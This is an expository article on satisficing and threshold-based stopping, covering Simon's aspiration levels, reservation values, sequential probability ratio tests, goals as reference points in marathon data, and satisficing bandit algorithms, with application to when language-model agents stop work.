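# Satisficing and threshold-based stopping in learned agents

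## What does it mean for an agent to stop when a result is good enough?

Satisficing means accepting a result that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. Someone who needs a coat for under £100 satisfices by buying the first one that fits, while someone trying to maximise would visit every shop in town before buying. Economists and psychologists have studied satisficing in people since the 1950s. It now matters for AI agents too, because people give them tasks with a stated standard, such as a score to reach or a set of tests to pass, and let them decide when to stop. An agent that stops at the standard saves time and money, but it may miss a far better result. An observer can also easily mistake it for an agent that stopped for a quite different reason.

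### Herbert Simon's account

The idea goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day assumed that a decision-maker knows the available options, can put a value on every outcome and computes which option is worth most. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a model that needs less computation. It scores an outcome 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, and the *aspiration level* is the value a result must reach to count as good enough for the agent.

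Simon gives the example of a house sale. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, so an offer of $14,000 gets a 0, while $16,000 and $25,000 both get a 1. Any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that offers often come one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to choose between the two. He added that a single step from 0 to 1 can be a decent approximation of the true satisfaction curve when each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last.

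An agent with an aspiration level can search less than one that wants the best option, because it can examine options in sequence and take the first that passes instead of evaluating all of them. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he examined fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning line and dropping any move that failed to produce one. However, the order of the search then affects the result. Two players with the same aspiration level may choose different winning moves, and nobody can predict which move each will choose without a theory of where each looks first.

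The aspiration level also changes. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find. It falls when they are scarce, which keeps the agent from searching forever for an option that does not exist. Simon also described another response to a failed search, in which the agent keeps its aspiration level and looks for options outside the set considered so far. He called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening the search rather than lowering its standard.

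As Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out in *Satisficing*, Simon left his model unnamed in 1955 and introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a *Psychological Review* article about an organism that survives with very limited mental abilities. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes a passage from Simon's autobiography that looks back on this work. There, Simon describes an organism that has several needs that can't be measured on a common scale and must meet all of them to survive. He compares it with natural selection, which in his view requires survivors to be fitter than the competitors they beat, but not the fittest creatures possible.

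Artinger and colleagues reduce the basic model to a short routine. The agent sets a level and searches until an option meets or exceeds it. If none does within a fixed period, the agent changes the level by a set amount and resumes searching. Used-car dealers work almost exactly like this. Artinger and Gigerenzer found in an earlier study that nearly all of them start with a high price, hold it for a fixed interval, then cut it, usually by a predetermined margin, and repeat until the car sells. Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors cut sooner, which suggests that they fit the routine to local conditions.

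Simon allowed for a separate aspiration level on each attribute of a choice. A buyer might want a house below some price and above some size, without trading one against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a mixed case from machine learning, where an engineer maximises a classifier's accuracy but only needs its running time and false alarm rate to be acceptable. Whether an agent satisfices therefore depends on which quantity is considered, even within a single task.

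### A thrifty way of maximising, or a different goal?

Writers disagree about what satisficing is. Many economists regard it as maximising that accounts for the effort of searching, so a sensible agent stops once the expected benefit of searching further no longer justifies the effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with the economist George Stigler's 1961 work and notes that economists still commonly treat limited decision-makers as maximisers under constraints. The appendix to Simon's own article contains a similar calculation. A house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers should set today's acceptance price equal to the sale price he can expect if he doesn't sell today and chooses well from then on. If waiting is worth $15,400 on average, he should take $15,500 and refuse $15,300. His acceptance price is an aspiration level, but he derives it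 by optimising, a method that formal stopping rules generalise.

Simon doubted that real sellers could do this. The calculation needs almost complete information about the offers in every later period, and he argued that an organism generally does not know what it will have to give up to search. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts the price.

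The rival reading is that a satisficer has a different goal from a maximiser. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) argue in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* that satisficing is "not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization". They argue that a maximiser aims for the single best option, and that not having reached it yet doesn't affect how the maximiser values the options in front of it. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes, and its behaviour changes once it enters that range. They cite foraging studies in which animals short of food tend to prefer variable food sources, while animals with enough prefer reliable ones.

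That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an animal that maximises its chance of surviving the night could make the same switch, gambling only when the safe option would leave it to starve. Artinger and colleagues note that maximising the probability of clearing a threshold is the same computation as maximising Simon's two-valued payoff. Satisficing can therefore always be described formally as maximising an unusual measure of value.

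The two readings predict different behaviour when search takes little effort. Suppose that another hour of looking takes no effort and would probably turn up something better. An agent that stopped to save effort now has a reason to continue, but an agent that values all results above the threshold equally does not. The second agent has no reason to stop either, though even slight effort will make it stop. When search takes a lot of effort, the two agents may stop at the same result, and then their final choices don't distinguish them. Artinger and colleagues draw this lesson from experiments on people, where researchers have had to record what each person inspected, in what order, and when the person stopped.

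They also argue that satisficing can fall short of optimisation when the options and their probabilities are known, but that a simple aspiration level can match or beat far more elaborate methods when these are unknown or the problem is too big to compute. The open-ended work that people give to AI agents mostly seems to be the second kind, because nobody knows before starting how good the best attainable program or experiment would be.

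### Agents that learn

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. A *learned agent* chooses its actions based on training, whereas older systems followed rules written by a programmer. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what happened, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. If ending the work is one of those actions, the policy also determines when the agent stops, whether or not anyone intended to train that behavior.

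The simplest setting for studying such agents is the *bandit problem*. The agent faces several options, called arms, each with an average reward that the agent does not know. It picks one arm at a time and learns only about the arm it picked. Normally the aim is the largest total reward. In the satisficing version, as Shinriki and colleagues define it, the agent only has to choose an arm whose average reward exceeds a given level, and there are algorithms designed for this. If the level is halfway between the average rewards of the best arm and the runner-up, only the best arm is acceptable, so the agent has to find it just as it would when maximising.

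A *language-model agent* is a language model, a neural network that generates text, with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, another program executes it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. A program called the *harness* runs this loop. It gives the model the task, keeps the record and enforces the *budget*, which is the most effort a run may use. *Effort* can mean steps, tool calls, experiments, time or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The harness can stop a model that would have continued, or make a model continue after it has tried to finish.

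Many runs end with a *completion declaration*, the agent's statement that the task is finished. The *verifier*, a program outside the agent, determines whether this is true by checking the result against the *success criterion*, the standard stated in the task. Some harnesses let the agent call the verifier any number of times, while others give it no verdict before it submits. Reward, success criterion and aspiration level are easy to confuse, but they can all differ. The reward shaped the agent during training, perhaps on unrelated tasks, while the success criterion applies to the current task. The aspiration level is how good a result has to be for the agent to actually stop.

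### A program that takes 60 seconds

Suppose an agent has three hours and must cut a program's running time from 60 seconds to below 10. After 20 minutes, the program runs in 9.5 seconds. A running time of 2 seconds is possible, but the agent can't know that yet.

A satisficer checks the result, perhaps twice, because 9.5 seconds is close to the threshold and timings vary. Then it declares the task complete and stops, having fully succeeded at the task as written. It has used about a ninth of its budget and left 7.5 seconds of *headroom*, the gap between the result it submits and the best result known to be attainable.

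A maximiser treats 9.5 seconds as its latest score. It saves that version, measures where the remaining time goes and tries a faster algorithm, keeping changes that help and discarding any that break the program. It continues until the three hours run out or it has good reason to think it can't improve the result further, and with luck it submits a version that takes close to 2 seconds. Its *termination lag*, the effort between first reaching a correct result and ending the run, may be as much as 160 minutes, compared with a minute or two for the satisficer. A maximiser that weighs the time it uses against the improvement would stop somewhere in between.

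Suppose instead that the agent measured the 9.5 seconds on a small test file, and that the program takes 14 seconds on the full input that the verifier uses. The agent wrongly believes it has finished and writes the same completion declaration at the same minute as the satisficer. This is *premature stopping*, which means ending a run before meeting the stated criterion. This agent needs a better measurement, whereas a stricter target would get a better result from the satisficer.

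An agent can also judge correctly that its result is good enough but wrongly conclude that it can't be improved. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a similar case. Tristan Hume, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's language models, a test for job applicants that involves speeding up code for a simulated chip. The model met Anthropic's passing threshold in under an hour and then stopped, having concluded that the speed at which the chip moves data to and from memory ruled out any further gain. After Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and by the two-hour mark it had matched the best human score for that time limit. A casual session with the model reached 1,790 clock cycles (fewer is better), 11.5 hours in a harness made for long runs reduced that to 1,487, and an improved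 harness later reached 1,363.

Hume attributes the first stop to the model's belief that it had run out of improvements, which would not be satisficing, although the timing alone suggests it was. The figure he supplied corrected a false belief about what was possible, but it also gave the model a higher target. He does not report whether the model knew the passing threshold. This single session cannot separate these explanations.

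### Four reasons for stopping

An agent satisfices on the stated criterion only if it stops because it has met that criterion. An agent that always quits after 20 minutes would also have submitted the 9.5-second result, but it would have stopped then even if it had missed the target.

Another agent stops because it wrongly believes it has met the criterion, like the one with the small test file. "Believes" is shorthand here for what the agent treated as settled, as shown in its record by the checks it ran, the checks it skipped, and the claims in its last message. A satisficer also believes it has met the criterion, so the verifier is needed to tell the two apart.

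An agent may also give up, ending the run at 14 seconds because it expects no further progress, even though it knows that 14 is too slow. In Simon's terms, the agent may in effect have lowered its aspiration level to 14 and accepted what it had. That would be satisficing in his sense, but with the agent's own standard in place of the task's. A more persistent agent would have kept the 10-second target and widened the search, say by rewriting the slow part in a faster language. An agent can also give up after meeting the standard, as happened in Hume's test if his explanation is right.

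Finally, the budget may run out. When the harness ends the run at three hours, we can infer very little about the agent's own standards from when it stopped. An agent cut off at 14 seconds might have been about to stop, or might have kept working for much longer. It is therefore useful to consider the *stopping hazard*, the chance that a run still in progress ends within the next step or interval. If meeting the criterion makes an agent stop, its hazard should jump at that point, and a run that hits the budget still provides evidence about every interval before the cut-off.

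An agent may also have a private standard, an aspiration level that nobody stated. If told to get a program's runtime below 10 seconds, it might aim for a tenfold speed-up and stop at 6. It looks like a maximiser while it works past the criterion, but then it stops with most of its budget unused. If the instruction was only "make this faster", there is no stated criterion to satisfice on, so a voluntary stop must come from a private standard, a judgement that more work isn't worth the effort, or giving up. Private standards matter more when the agent has a second program to speed up in the same three hours, because the time it uses to get the first from 9.5 seconds to 6 is no longer available for the second. This can prevent *joint success*, which means meeting the criteria of all assigned tasks in one run.

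## What do threshold models predict about effort?

Simon's house seller based his acceptance price on what he could expect to get by waiting. Economists and statisticians have turned calculations like his into general models of stopping. These models predict how long an agent will work and how good its result will be, if we know how much the agent values a better result and what it gives up by working longer. They also predict how both will change when someone moves the threshold or makes the work easier, which an experimenter can test.

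### The reservation value

Suppose that an agent obtains results one at a time, for example by generating complete solutions and scoring them. Each attempt, or draw, costs c. The agent knows how likely each score is, keeps its best result so far and may stop at any time. If its best score is y and the next one is X, another draw improves the result by X − y when X is higher and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement is E[max(X − y, 0)], where E means the average over all possible scores. It shrinks as y rises, because a better result is harder to beat. The agent should therefore draw again while the average improvement exceeds c. The *reservation value* z is the score at which the two are equal:

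c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The agent stops at the first result that reaches the threshold z. It only has to look one draw ahead, because its best score so far never falls, so a draw that isn't worth the effort now won't be worth it later either.

If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a new score beats z with probability 1 − z, by an average of (1 − z)/2 when it does. The expected gain from another draw is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to the cost per draw, c, gives the reservation value z = 1 − √(2c). With a cost of 0.02, the agent should stop at the first score of at least 0.8. One draw in five reaches that level, so the search takes five draws on average. If the cost falls to 0.005, the reservation value rises to 0.9 and the average search to ten draws.

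If each draw deducts 0.02 from the final score, the best threshold is 0.8. An agent using it needs five draws on average, which deduct 0.10 from an average score of 0.90 and leave 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the average score to 0.95, but the extra draws bring the deduction to 0.20 and leave 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent needs only two draws on average but ends up with 0.71.

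*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended the rule to options that differ from one another. Its searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and reward distribution, and she may keep only one reward. Each box has a reservation value calculated from these three properties. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation value next and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

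The best option to try first can be the one that is worth less on its own. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product more cheaply. A safe project costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. A risky one costs 20, takes twice as long and saves 240 with probability 0.2, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the safe project alone is worth 55.5 and the risky one 19.7. The company still does slightly better by starting with the risky project (56.3 against 55.9), because it can stop if that project succeeds and develop the safe one if it fails.

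The reservation value depends on how likely the results above it are and how good they are. Making the bad results worse doesn't change it. An agent's beliefs about the best attainable results therefore affect when it stops more than its beliefs about typical results do. Hume gave Claude this kind of information by hinting at what score was possible.

Pandora's acceptance level falls during a long search, as Simon's aspiration level can, but only because she opens the most promising boxes first. She knows all the odds from the start, so a falling standard does not by itself show that an agent has been disappointed.

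When a box contains either a fixed reward R, with probability p, or nothing, its reservation value is R − c/p. For a reward of 10, an approach that costs 0.5 to try is worth trying if it works one time in ten, since c/p is 5, but not if it works one time in 25, since c/p is then 12.5. An agent with several such approaches should try them in order of c/p, starting with the lowest, and give up when the lowest remaining c/p exceeds R.

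Weitzman called many of the model's assumptions unrealistic. For example, it leaves out parallel search and learning about one option from another. Learning seems especially important for an agent on an unfamiliar task. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) explains that a searcher who doesn't know the distribution also learns from each result what else it might find, so a simple cutoff may not be optimal. An agent that expected no score above 1 might sensibly stop at 0.9 but continue after an unexpected 3, because the 3 shows that scores can be much higher than it expected. The paper also finds a class of search problems in which a cutoff remains optimal, although the cutoff changes with the searcher's beliefs.

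Researchers already use these rules to control how many answers a language model generates. *BEACON* (2025), a framework for this, uses the classical reservation value as its theoretical background. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat each generated answer as a box that takes effort to open, and their algorithm learns the stopping threshold as it goes. It performed as well as the usual method of generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the best, but generated 15–35% fewer answers on average. In these systems an outside algorithm decides when to stop, so the savings are not evidence that a language model left to itself would stop at the same point.

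### A threshold on evidence

A reservation value is only useful if the agent can see how good each result is. Often it can't. For example, a program that passes a few tests may still be wrong, so the agent has to decide how much checking is enough. The classic model for this decision is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Its threshold applies to the evidence that a result is correct, whereas a reservation value applies to how much the result is worth.

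The test compares two hypotheses, here that a solution is correct and that it is wrong. After each check, the agent divides the probability of the outcome if the solution is correct by its probability if the solution is wrong, then multiplies a running product by this ratio. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, the agent accepts the solution once the product reaches an upper bound, rejects it once the product falls to a lower bound, and otherwise runs another check.

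The error rates the agent tolerates determine the bounds. Any series of outcomes that ends at an upper bound B is at least B times as probable for a correct solution as for a wrong one. If the agent is to accept 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, B can be at most 0.95/0.05 = 19. The standard approximation sets B to 19 and the lower bound to 1/19.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and makes the upper bound ln 19 = 2.94. Suppose that 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones pass a check. A pass is three times as probable for a correct solution, so it adds ln 3 = 1.10. Two passes add up to 2.20 and three to 3.30, so three passes are enough to accept the solution. Failures count for more, because 70% of wrong solutions fail the check and only 10% of correct ones do. Each failure subtracts ln 7 = 1.95. An agent whose first check fails needs five passes in a row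 to accept the solution, but rejects it if the second check also fails.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates at least as low, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it often saves half or more of the observations that a fixed-length test would use.

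Three passes are only enough if the checks are independent. Rerunning the same test on the same program normally gives the same result whether the program is right or wrong, so the rerun adds no evidence. An agent that counts three identical reruns as three passes will appear careful but stop prematurely, on the evidence of one check. The number of passes needed also depends on how often the agent's solutions are correct. If only one in ten is correct, three passes raise the chance that a given solution is correct to 75%, and the agent needs five to get above 95%.

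Most real tasks involve both a threshold on value and a threshold on evidence. The agent that got its program down to 9.5 seconds has met the 10-second limit only if its timing is accurate. If timing errors follow a bell curve, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of timings needed for the same confidence. The agent may therefore find it easier to speed the program up to 8 seconds than to confirm that its current running time is below 10. It would then appear to be following a stricter limit of its own, even though it was only making sure that it met the 10-second limit.

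Evidence thresholds can also determine when to stop sampling from a language model. In a method called self-consistency, a program samples many answers to one question and takes the most common. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) say in *ConSol* that this often takes 40 to 64 samples. They used Wald's test to stop sampling once the answers were consistent enough, and report comparable accuracy with much less computation. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes related methods, some of which stop when the leading answer is stable, while others set the number of samples by a question's estimated difficulty. Agreement among samples is evidence of which answer the model gives most often, but that answer can still be wrong.

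### Graded and pass/fail payoffs

Agents often improve a single result instead of drawing new ones, and each hour tends to improve it less than the one before. A simple model sets quality after e hours to 1 − exp(−e), which rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 1. Each hour of work reduces the agent's payoff by 1.

Suppose the payoff is graded and equals 10 times quality. After e hours, further work adds 10 × exp(−e) to the payoff per hour. The agent should continue until this rate falls to 1, the cost of an hour, which happens after ln 10 ≈ 2.3 hours, at a quality of 0.9. Now suppose the agent gets 10 for reaching a target quality t and nothing for falling short. Reaching t takes −ln(1 − t) hours. The agent should work exactly that long if the hours cost less than the payoff, and not at all if they cost more.

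| Payoff | Hours worked | Quality reached | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × quality | 2.3 | 0.90 | 6.7 |
| 10 for reaching 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 8.8 |
| 10 for reaching 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 7.0 |
| 2 for reaching 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold can therefore lower or raise effort. In this example, the agent works less than it would under the graded payoff if the target is below 0.9, and more if the target is above 0.9 and still worth reaching. With a payoff of 2, reaching 0.95 isn't worth three hours of work, so the agent does nothing.

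A target may also be out of reach. With a budget of 2.5 hours, the agent can't get quality above 0.92, so a target of 0.95 gives it no reason to start. Under the graded payoff, it would still have worked for 2.3 hours and reached a quality of 0.9. An agent that doesn't know its limits in advance will probably start anyway, notice that progress is too slow and give up partway.

The two kinds of payoff can also occur together. Suppose the agent gets 10 for reaching 0.7 and a graded bonus of 2 times quality. Once it reaches 0.7, further work earns only 0.6 per hour from the bonus, too little to offset the effort, so it stops there. An agent can therefore stop exactly at a threshold even though it places some value on a better result. If the bonus were 5 times quality, this agent would continue to 0.8.

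A learned agent doesn't pay for its tokens or time, so "payoff" and "cost" in these models describe how it behaves. Training may have produced that behaviour, for instance by rewarding only results that pass. If a second task were waiting, each hour spent on the first would have a higher cost.

### Goals as reference points

*Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) uses prospect theory to explain why people often work harder to reach a goal even when nobody pays them for it. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a neutral point, and the paper presents evidence that a goal acts as that point. People dislike missing a goal more than they like beating it by the same amount (loss aversion), and each step matters less the further they are from the goal, on either side. Together these properties imply that effort should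 increase as a person approaches the goal and drop once they have passed it.

*Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014) tested for threshold effects in 9,524,071 marathon finishing times. Most runners receive no money for their finishing time, and many aim for a round number. If only ability and preparation mattered, the times should form a smooth curve. Instead, 51.4% more runners finished in the minute just under three hours than in the minute just over, and the difference at four hours was 29.6%. The later journal version uses 9,789,093 times and also reports bunching at round numbers.

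Allen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The bunching also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no official pacemakers, and at times that didn't qualify the runner for the Boston Marathon. Some of it comes from planning, since runners already bunch slightly at three-hour pace after 10 kilometres. At that point, there are 5.1% more runners on that pace than a smooth curve would predict, and the excess grows to 28.2% by the finish.

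The rest comes from effort near the end. Runners on pace for a time between 3:55 and 4:02 slowed by only 6–8% over the last 2.195 kilometres, while those on pace for 3:45–3:55 or 4:05–4:15 slowed by about 8–11%. About a quarter of all runners sped up over that stretch, compared with about 35% of those right on target for a round number.

Bunching at a goal can arise because people who would have fallen just short try harder, or because people who would have done much better relax, so bunching alone doesn't show that anyone eased off. The marathon evidence fits extra effort better. Runners comfortably inside four hours slowed about as much as those who had little hope of beating it, while those near the four-hour mark slowed less. The marathon results are therefore less direct evidence than they first appear about whether agents reduce their effort once they meet a criterion.

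Runners' finishing times provide some support for Simon's idea that people lower their aspiration level when they can't reach it. Allen and colleagues looked at runners who reached halfway on pace to beat a round-number time by at least 15 minutes but then slowed badly. These runners still bunched a little just ahead of that slower time, which suggests that some of them adopted it as a new goal during the race.

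*Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* examined how runners' satisfaction varied with how far they beat or missed their own time goals. It found the pattern that prospect theory predicts and also a sudden jump in satisfaction at the goal, which the theory doesn't include. Simon's two-valued payoff includes only the jump, but runners seem to have both, so they are still more satisfied when they beat the goal by more.

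Deciding whether to retake the SAT, a college entrance exam, is closer to a stopping decision, because the student already has a score and can choose to keep it. Pope and Simonsohn (2011), in *Round Numbers as Goals*, found that students were more likely to retake the exam after scoring just below a round number than just above one. But admissions offices may also treat round numbers as important, so the students may have been responding to a real reward.

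*Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2017) reports two field experiments with almost 4,000 students in total. Asking students to set a goal for how many practice exams to complete led them to complete more of them and do better in the course. Asking them to set a goal for grades or exam scores had a small effect that was not statistically significant. Clark and colleagues suggest that the results differed because students control how many practice exams they complete and know the number at once, whereas a grade comes later and depends partly on chance. By analogy, a learned agent might respond more strongly to a count it can check as it works than to a score it sees only after submitting.

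### Adding a nearer target

People who set a difficult target often add an easier one for those who can't reach the difficult one. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can reduce total improvement. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent has a starting skill level and a limit on how much it can improve. It moves to the nearest target above its starting level, or stays where it is if no target is within reach.

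Suppose two agents start at levels 0 and 4 and can each improve by up to 10. With a single target at 10, they improve by 10 and 6, or 16 in total. If we add a target at 5, both agents stop there, so they improve by 5 and 1, or 6 in total.

A nearer target can also help, depending on where it is. If the same two agents can improve by only 6 each, the agent at 0 can't reach a single target at 10, and the total improvement is 6. Adding a second target at 4 raises the total improvement to 10, because the agent at 0 moves up to 4 and the other, which is already at 4, still continues to 10. This fits a general result derived by Ahmadi and colleagues that the best targets can always be placed either where some agent starts or at the furthest point that some agent can reach.

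*Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about when agents give up. In its model, a decision-maker sets one threshold, and only agents that start close enough to it invest any effort. Raising the threshold also raises the starting point an agent needs, so fewer agents try.

Ahmadi and colleagues assumed, rather than observed, that agents stop at the nearest target. In the example with hours and quality, going from 0.7 to 0.95 takes another 1.8 hours. An agent that gets 10 for reaching 0.7 will stop there if reaching 0.95 adds 1 to its payoff, but will continue if it adds 3. An instruction such as "get below 10 seconds, and ideally below 3" might therefore produce less work than "get below 3 seconds", but only if the agent places little value on the second target.

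### Predictions for learned agents

A satisficer's stopping hazard jumps when it meets the stated criterion, or a few steps later if it checks its result first. The hazard of an agent with a reservation value also jumps, but at the agent's own value. Changing the stated criterion distinguishes the two, because only the satisficer's jump moves with it. The record must also include the quality of the result. In the example with uniform scores and a reservation value of 0.8, each draw has a 20% chance of ending the run, which looks like random stopping if only the number of draws is recorded. With the scores recorded too, the hazard is 0 when the best score so far is below 0.8 and 1 when it is above.

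If an agent improves its work in small steps, its final results should bunch just past the criterion. Large steps make this bunching less clear. For example, an agent that draws independent scores uniformly between 0 and 1 and stops at the first one above 0.8 will submit scores spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, although it satisfices perfectly. Runs of the same agent without a stated criterion are a useful baseline because they show where its results would have ended up anyway.

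Effort should rise with the target while the target is attainable. In the example with a payoff of 10, raising the target from 0.7 to 0.95 increases the work from 1.2 hours to 3.0. Effort should fall sharply once the agent judges the target too difficult, so an experiment that compares only an easy target with an impossible one could miss the rise in between. An agent that always stops after about the same amount of work would show neither the rise nor the fall.

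An agent with a graded payoff should search longer when each hour costs less. In the example, halving the hourly cost raises this agent's search time from 2.3 hours to 3.0 and the quality it reaches from 0.9 to 0.95. A pass/fail agent should respond only if the target was not worth reaching at the old cost. The agent that gets 10 for reaching 0.7 still stops after 1.2 hours, because it has nothing to gain from continuing. The agent that gets 2 for reaching 0.95 goes from doing nothing to working three hours.

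## How do reinforcement learning agents built to satisfice behave?

Researchers have built several reinforcement learning agents that satisfice by design. Most work on the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown average rewards. Once an arm looks good enough, these agents stop exploring the others and keep choosing it for the rest of the run. The designer knows the exact threshold for "good enough", called the aspiration level, and can change it, so its effect on the agent's behavior is easy to see.

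### Policy satisficing and Risk-sensitive Satisficing

The simplest design, which *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) calls *policy satisficing*, closely follows Simon's description. The agent tracks each arm's average reward and picks an arm at random if no average is above the aspiration level. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the highest average, and it goes back to picking at random if every average later drops below the level.

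Random search ignores most of what the agent has learned. The agent is as likely to retry an arm that has failed 50 times in a row as one it has barely tried. *Risk-sensitive Satisficing* (RS) also takes the number of trials into account. It gives each arm a value and always picks the arm with the highest one:

value = share of past trials × (average reward − aspiration level)

Suppose arm A has had 80 trials with an average reward of 0.5, and arm B has had 20 trials with an average of 0.4. At an aspiration level of 0.6, A's value is 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and B's is 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. The agent tries B, even though B's average is lower, because it has less evidence that B is unsatisfactory. Lowering the aspiration level to 0.45 changes the values to +0.04 for A and −0.01 for B, so the agent stays with A.

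Using the number of trials instead of the share gives the same ranking and shows how long the agent will stay with B. At an aspiration level of 0.6, A is then worth −8 and B is worth −4. Each new trial adds the reward minus the aspiration level to the chosen arm's value. If B's true average is 0.4, its value drops by 0.2 per trial on average, so the agent returns to A after about 20 trials, and it would leave an arm with a lower average sooner.

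Shinriki and colleagues show that RS behaves as if it estimated each arm's reward by mixing the observed average with the aspiration level. The observed average gets a weight equal to the arm's share of trials. At an aspiration level of 0.6, this makes A's estimate 0.52 and B's 0.56. In effect, the agent treats an arm it has neglected as about good enough. In one simulation, the agent had to alternate between a good arm and a bad one for 100 steps, then could choose freely. It abandoned the bad arm, which gave a reward 20% of the time, but its estimate for that arm gradually rose to the aspiration level of 0.6, even though it had received no new evidence about the arm and retained all its earlier observations.

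### Satisficing regret

Researchers usually score a bandit agent by its *regret*, the average reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. A satisficer can score badly on this measure even when it does exactly what its designer wants. *Satisficing regret* therefore measures how far the chosen arm's average reward falls below the aspiration level, and is zero if the arm meets that level.

Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the aspiration level is 0.6. Choosing the 0.7 arm 100 times adds 20 to ordinary regret, because its average reward is 0.2 below the best arm's, but adds nothing to satisficing regret, because it is above the aspiration level. Choosing the 0.4 arm 100 times adds 50 to ordinary regret and 20 to satisficing regret.

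An agent that knows nothing about the rewards in advance can never be certain which arm is best, so it has to keep checking the others, and its ordinary regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that the regret of RS stays finite if its aspiration level is halfway between the average rewards of the two best arms, because only the best arm is then satisfactory. They concede that supplying such a level is a kind of cheating, since it reveals something about the rewards. Their proof uses approximations, so their simulations are an important check on it.

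The two-armed simulations used arms that paid out with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, or 0.501 and 0.499. The proof gives an upper limit on regret of about 50 for the first pair and about 500 for the second, which is harder to tell apart. RS's average regret over 1,000 runs stayed below the limit for each pair. After a million trials, RS chose the better arm almost every time, even with the harder pair.

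Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also compared algorithms on 100 arms with random payout probabilities. RS settled on the best arm fastest. Policy satisficing had the same aspiration level, but its regret rose quickly because it searched at random for the one satisfactory arm in 100. RS beat UCB1-Tuned, a standard algorithm that favours arms whose averages are still uncertain. But UCB1-Tuned had no prior information about the rewards, so RS's advantage may come largely from being given a well-placed aspiration level.

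### How sure does the agent have to be?

Because an arm may have done well so far only by luck, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) gives the agent two thresholds. The *satisfaction threshold* is an aspiration level, the average reward an arm must have. The *sufficiency threshold*, δ, is the chance of being wrong that the agent tolerates. With δ = 0.05, the agent accepts an arm once it is more than 95% confident that the arm meets the satisfaction threshold. These correspond to the value and evidence thresholds in the classical stopping models.

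The agent makes an optimistic estimate for each arm by adding a margin for uncertainty to the arm's average. It may pick any arm whose optimistic estimate reaches the satisfaction threshold, so it can stay with a satisfactory arm even when another looks more promising. If δ is zero, the margin has to allow for ever smaller chances of error as time passes, and the agent keeps returning to doubtful arms. If δ is above zero, the margin shrinks with each trial of an arm, and the agent eventually stops checking.

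Reverdy and colleagues simulated four arms with average rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. With a satisfaction threshold of 2.5, satisficing regret kept growing logarithmically when δ was 0 but levelled off when δ was 0.05. Their formula implies that the agent needs at most about 9 trials of the worst arm to reduce the chance of wrongly choosing it to 5%. For the arm with an average of 2, which is only 0.5 below the threshold, the limit is about 73 trials.

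In another test, an agent looking for the best arm accepted a 5% chance of error instead of seeking certainty. It switched between arms about half as often and earned almost as much reward. This would be a good trade wherever frequent switching is a problem.

However, their definition counts no regret once the agent is confident enough, even if it has settled on an unsatisfactory arm. An agent that stops exploring too early because of a lucky streak can therefore look like a successful satisficer. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi object that the finite regret result depends on this changed definition, whereas their own result uses ordinary regret.

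Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, study an agent that wants any arm above a given level. Their algorithm, SAT-UCB, chooses among the arms whose observed average rewards meet the level. If none do, it explores as a standard algorithm would, picking the arm with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus. They prove that satisficing regret, which counts mistakes even when the agent was confident, can stay below a constant if a satisfactory arm exists. They report that SAT-UCB beat standard algorithms at satisficing and did well on the ordinary bandit problem.

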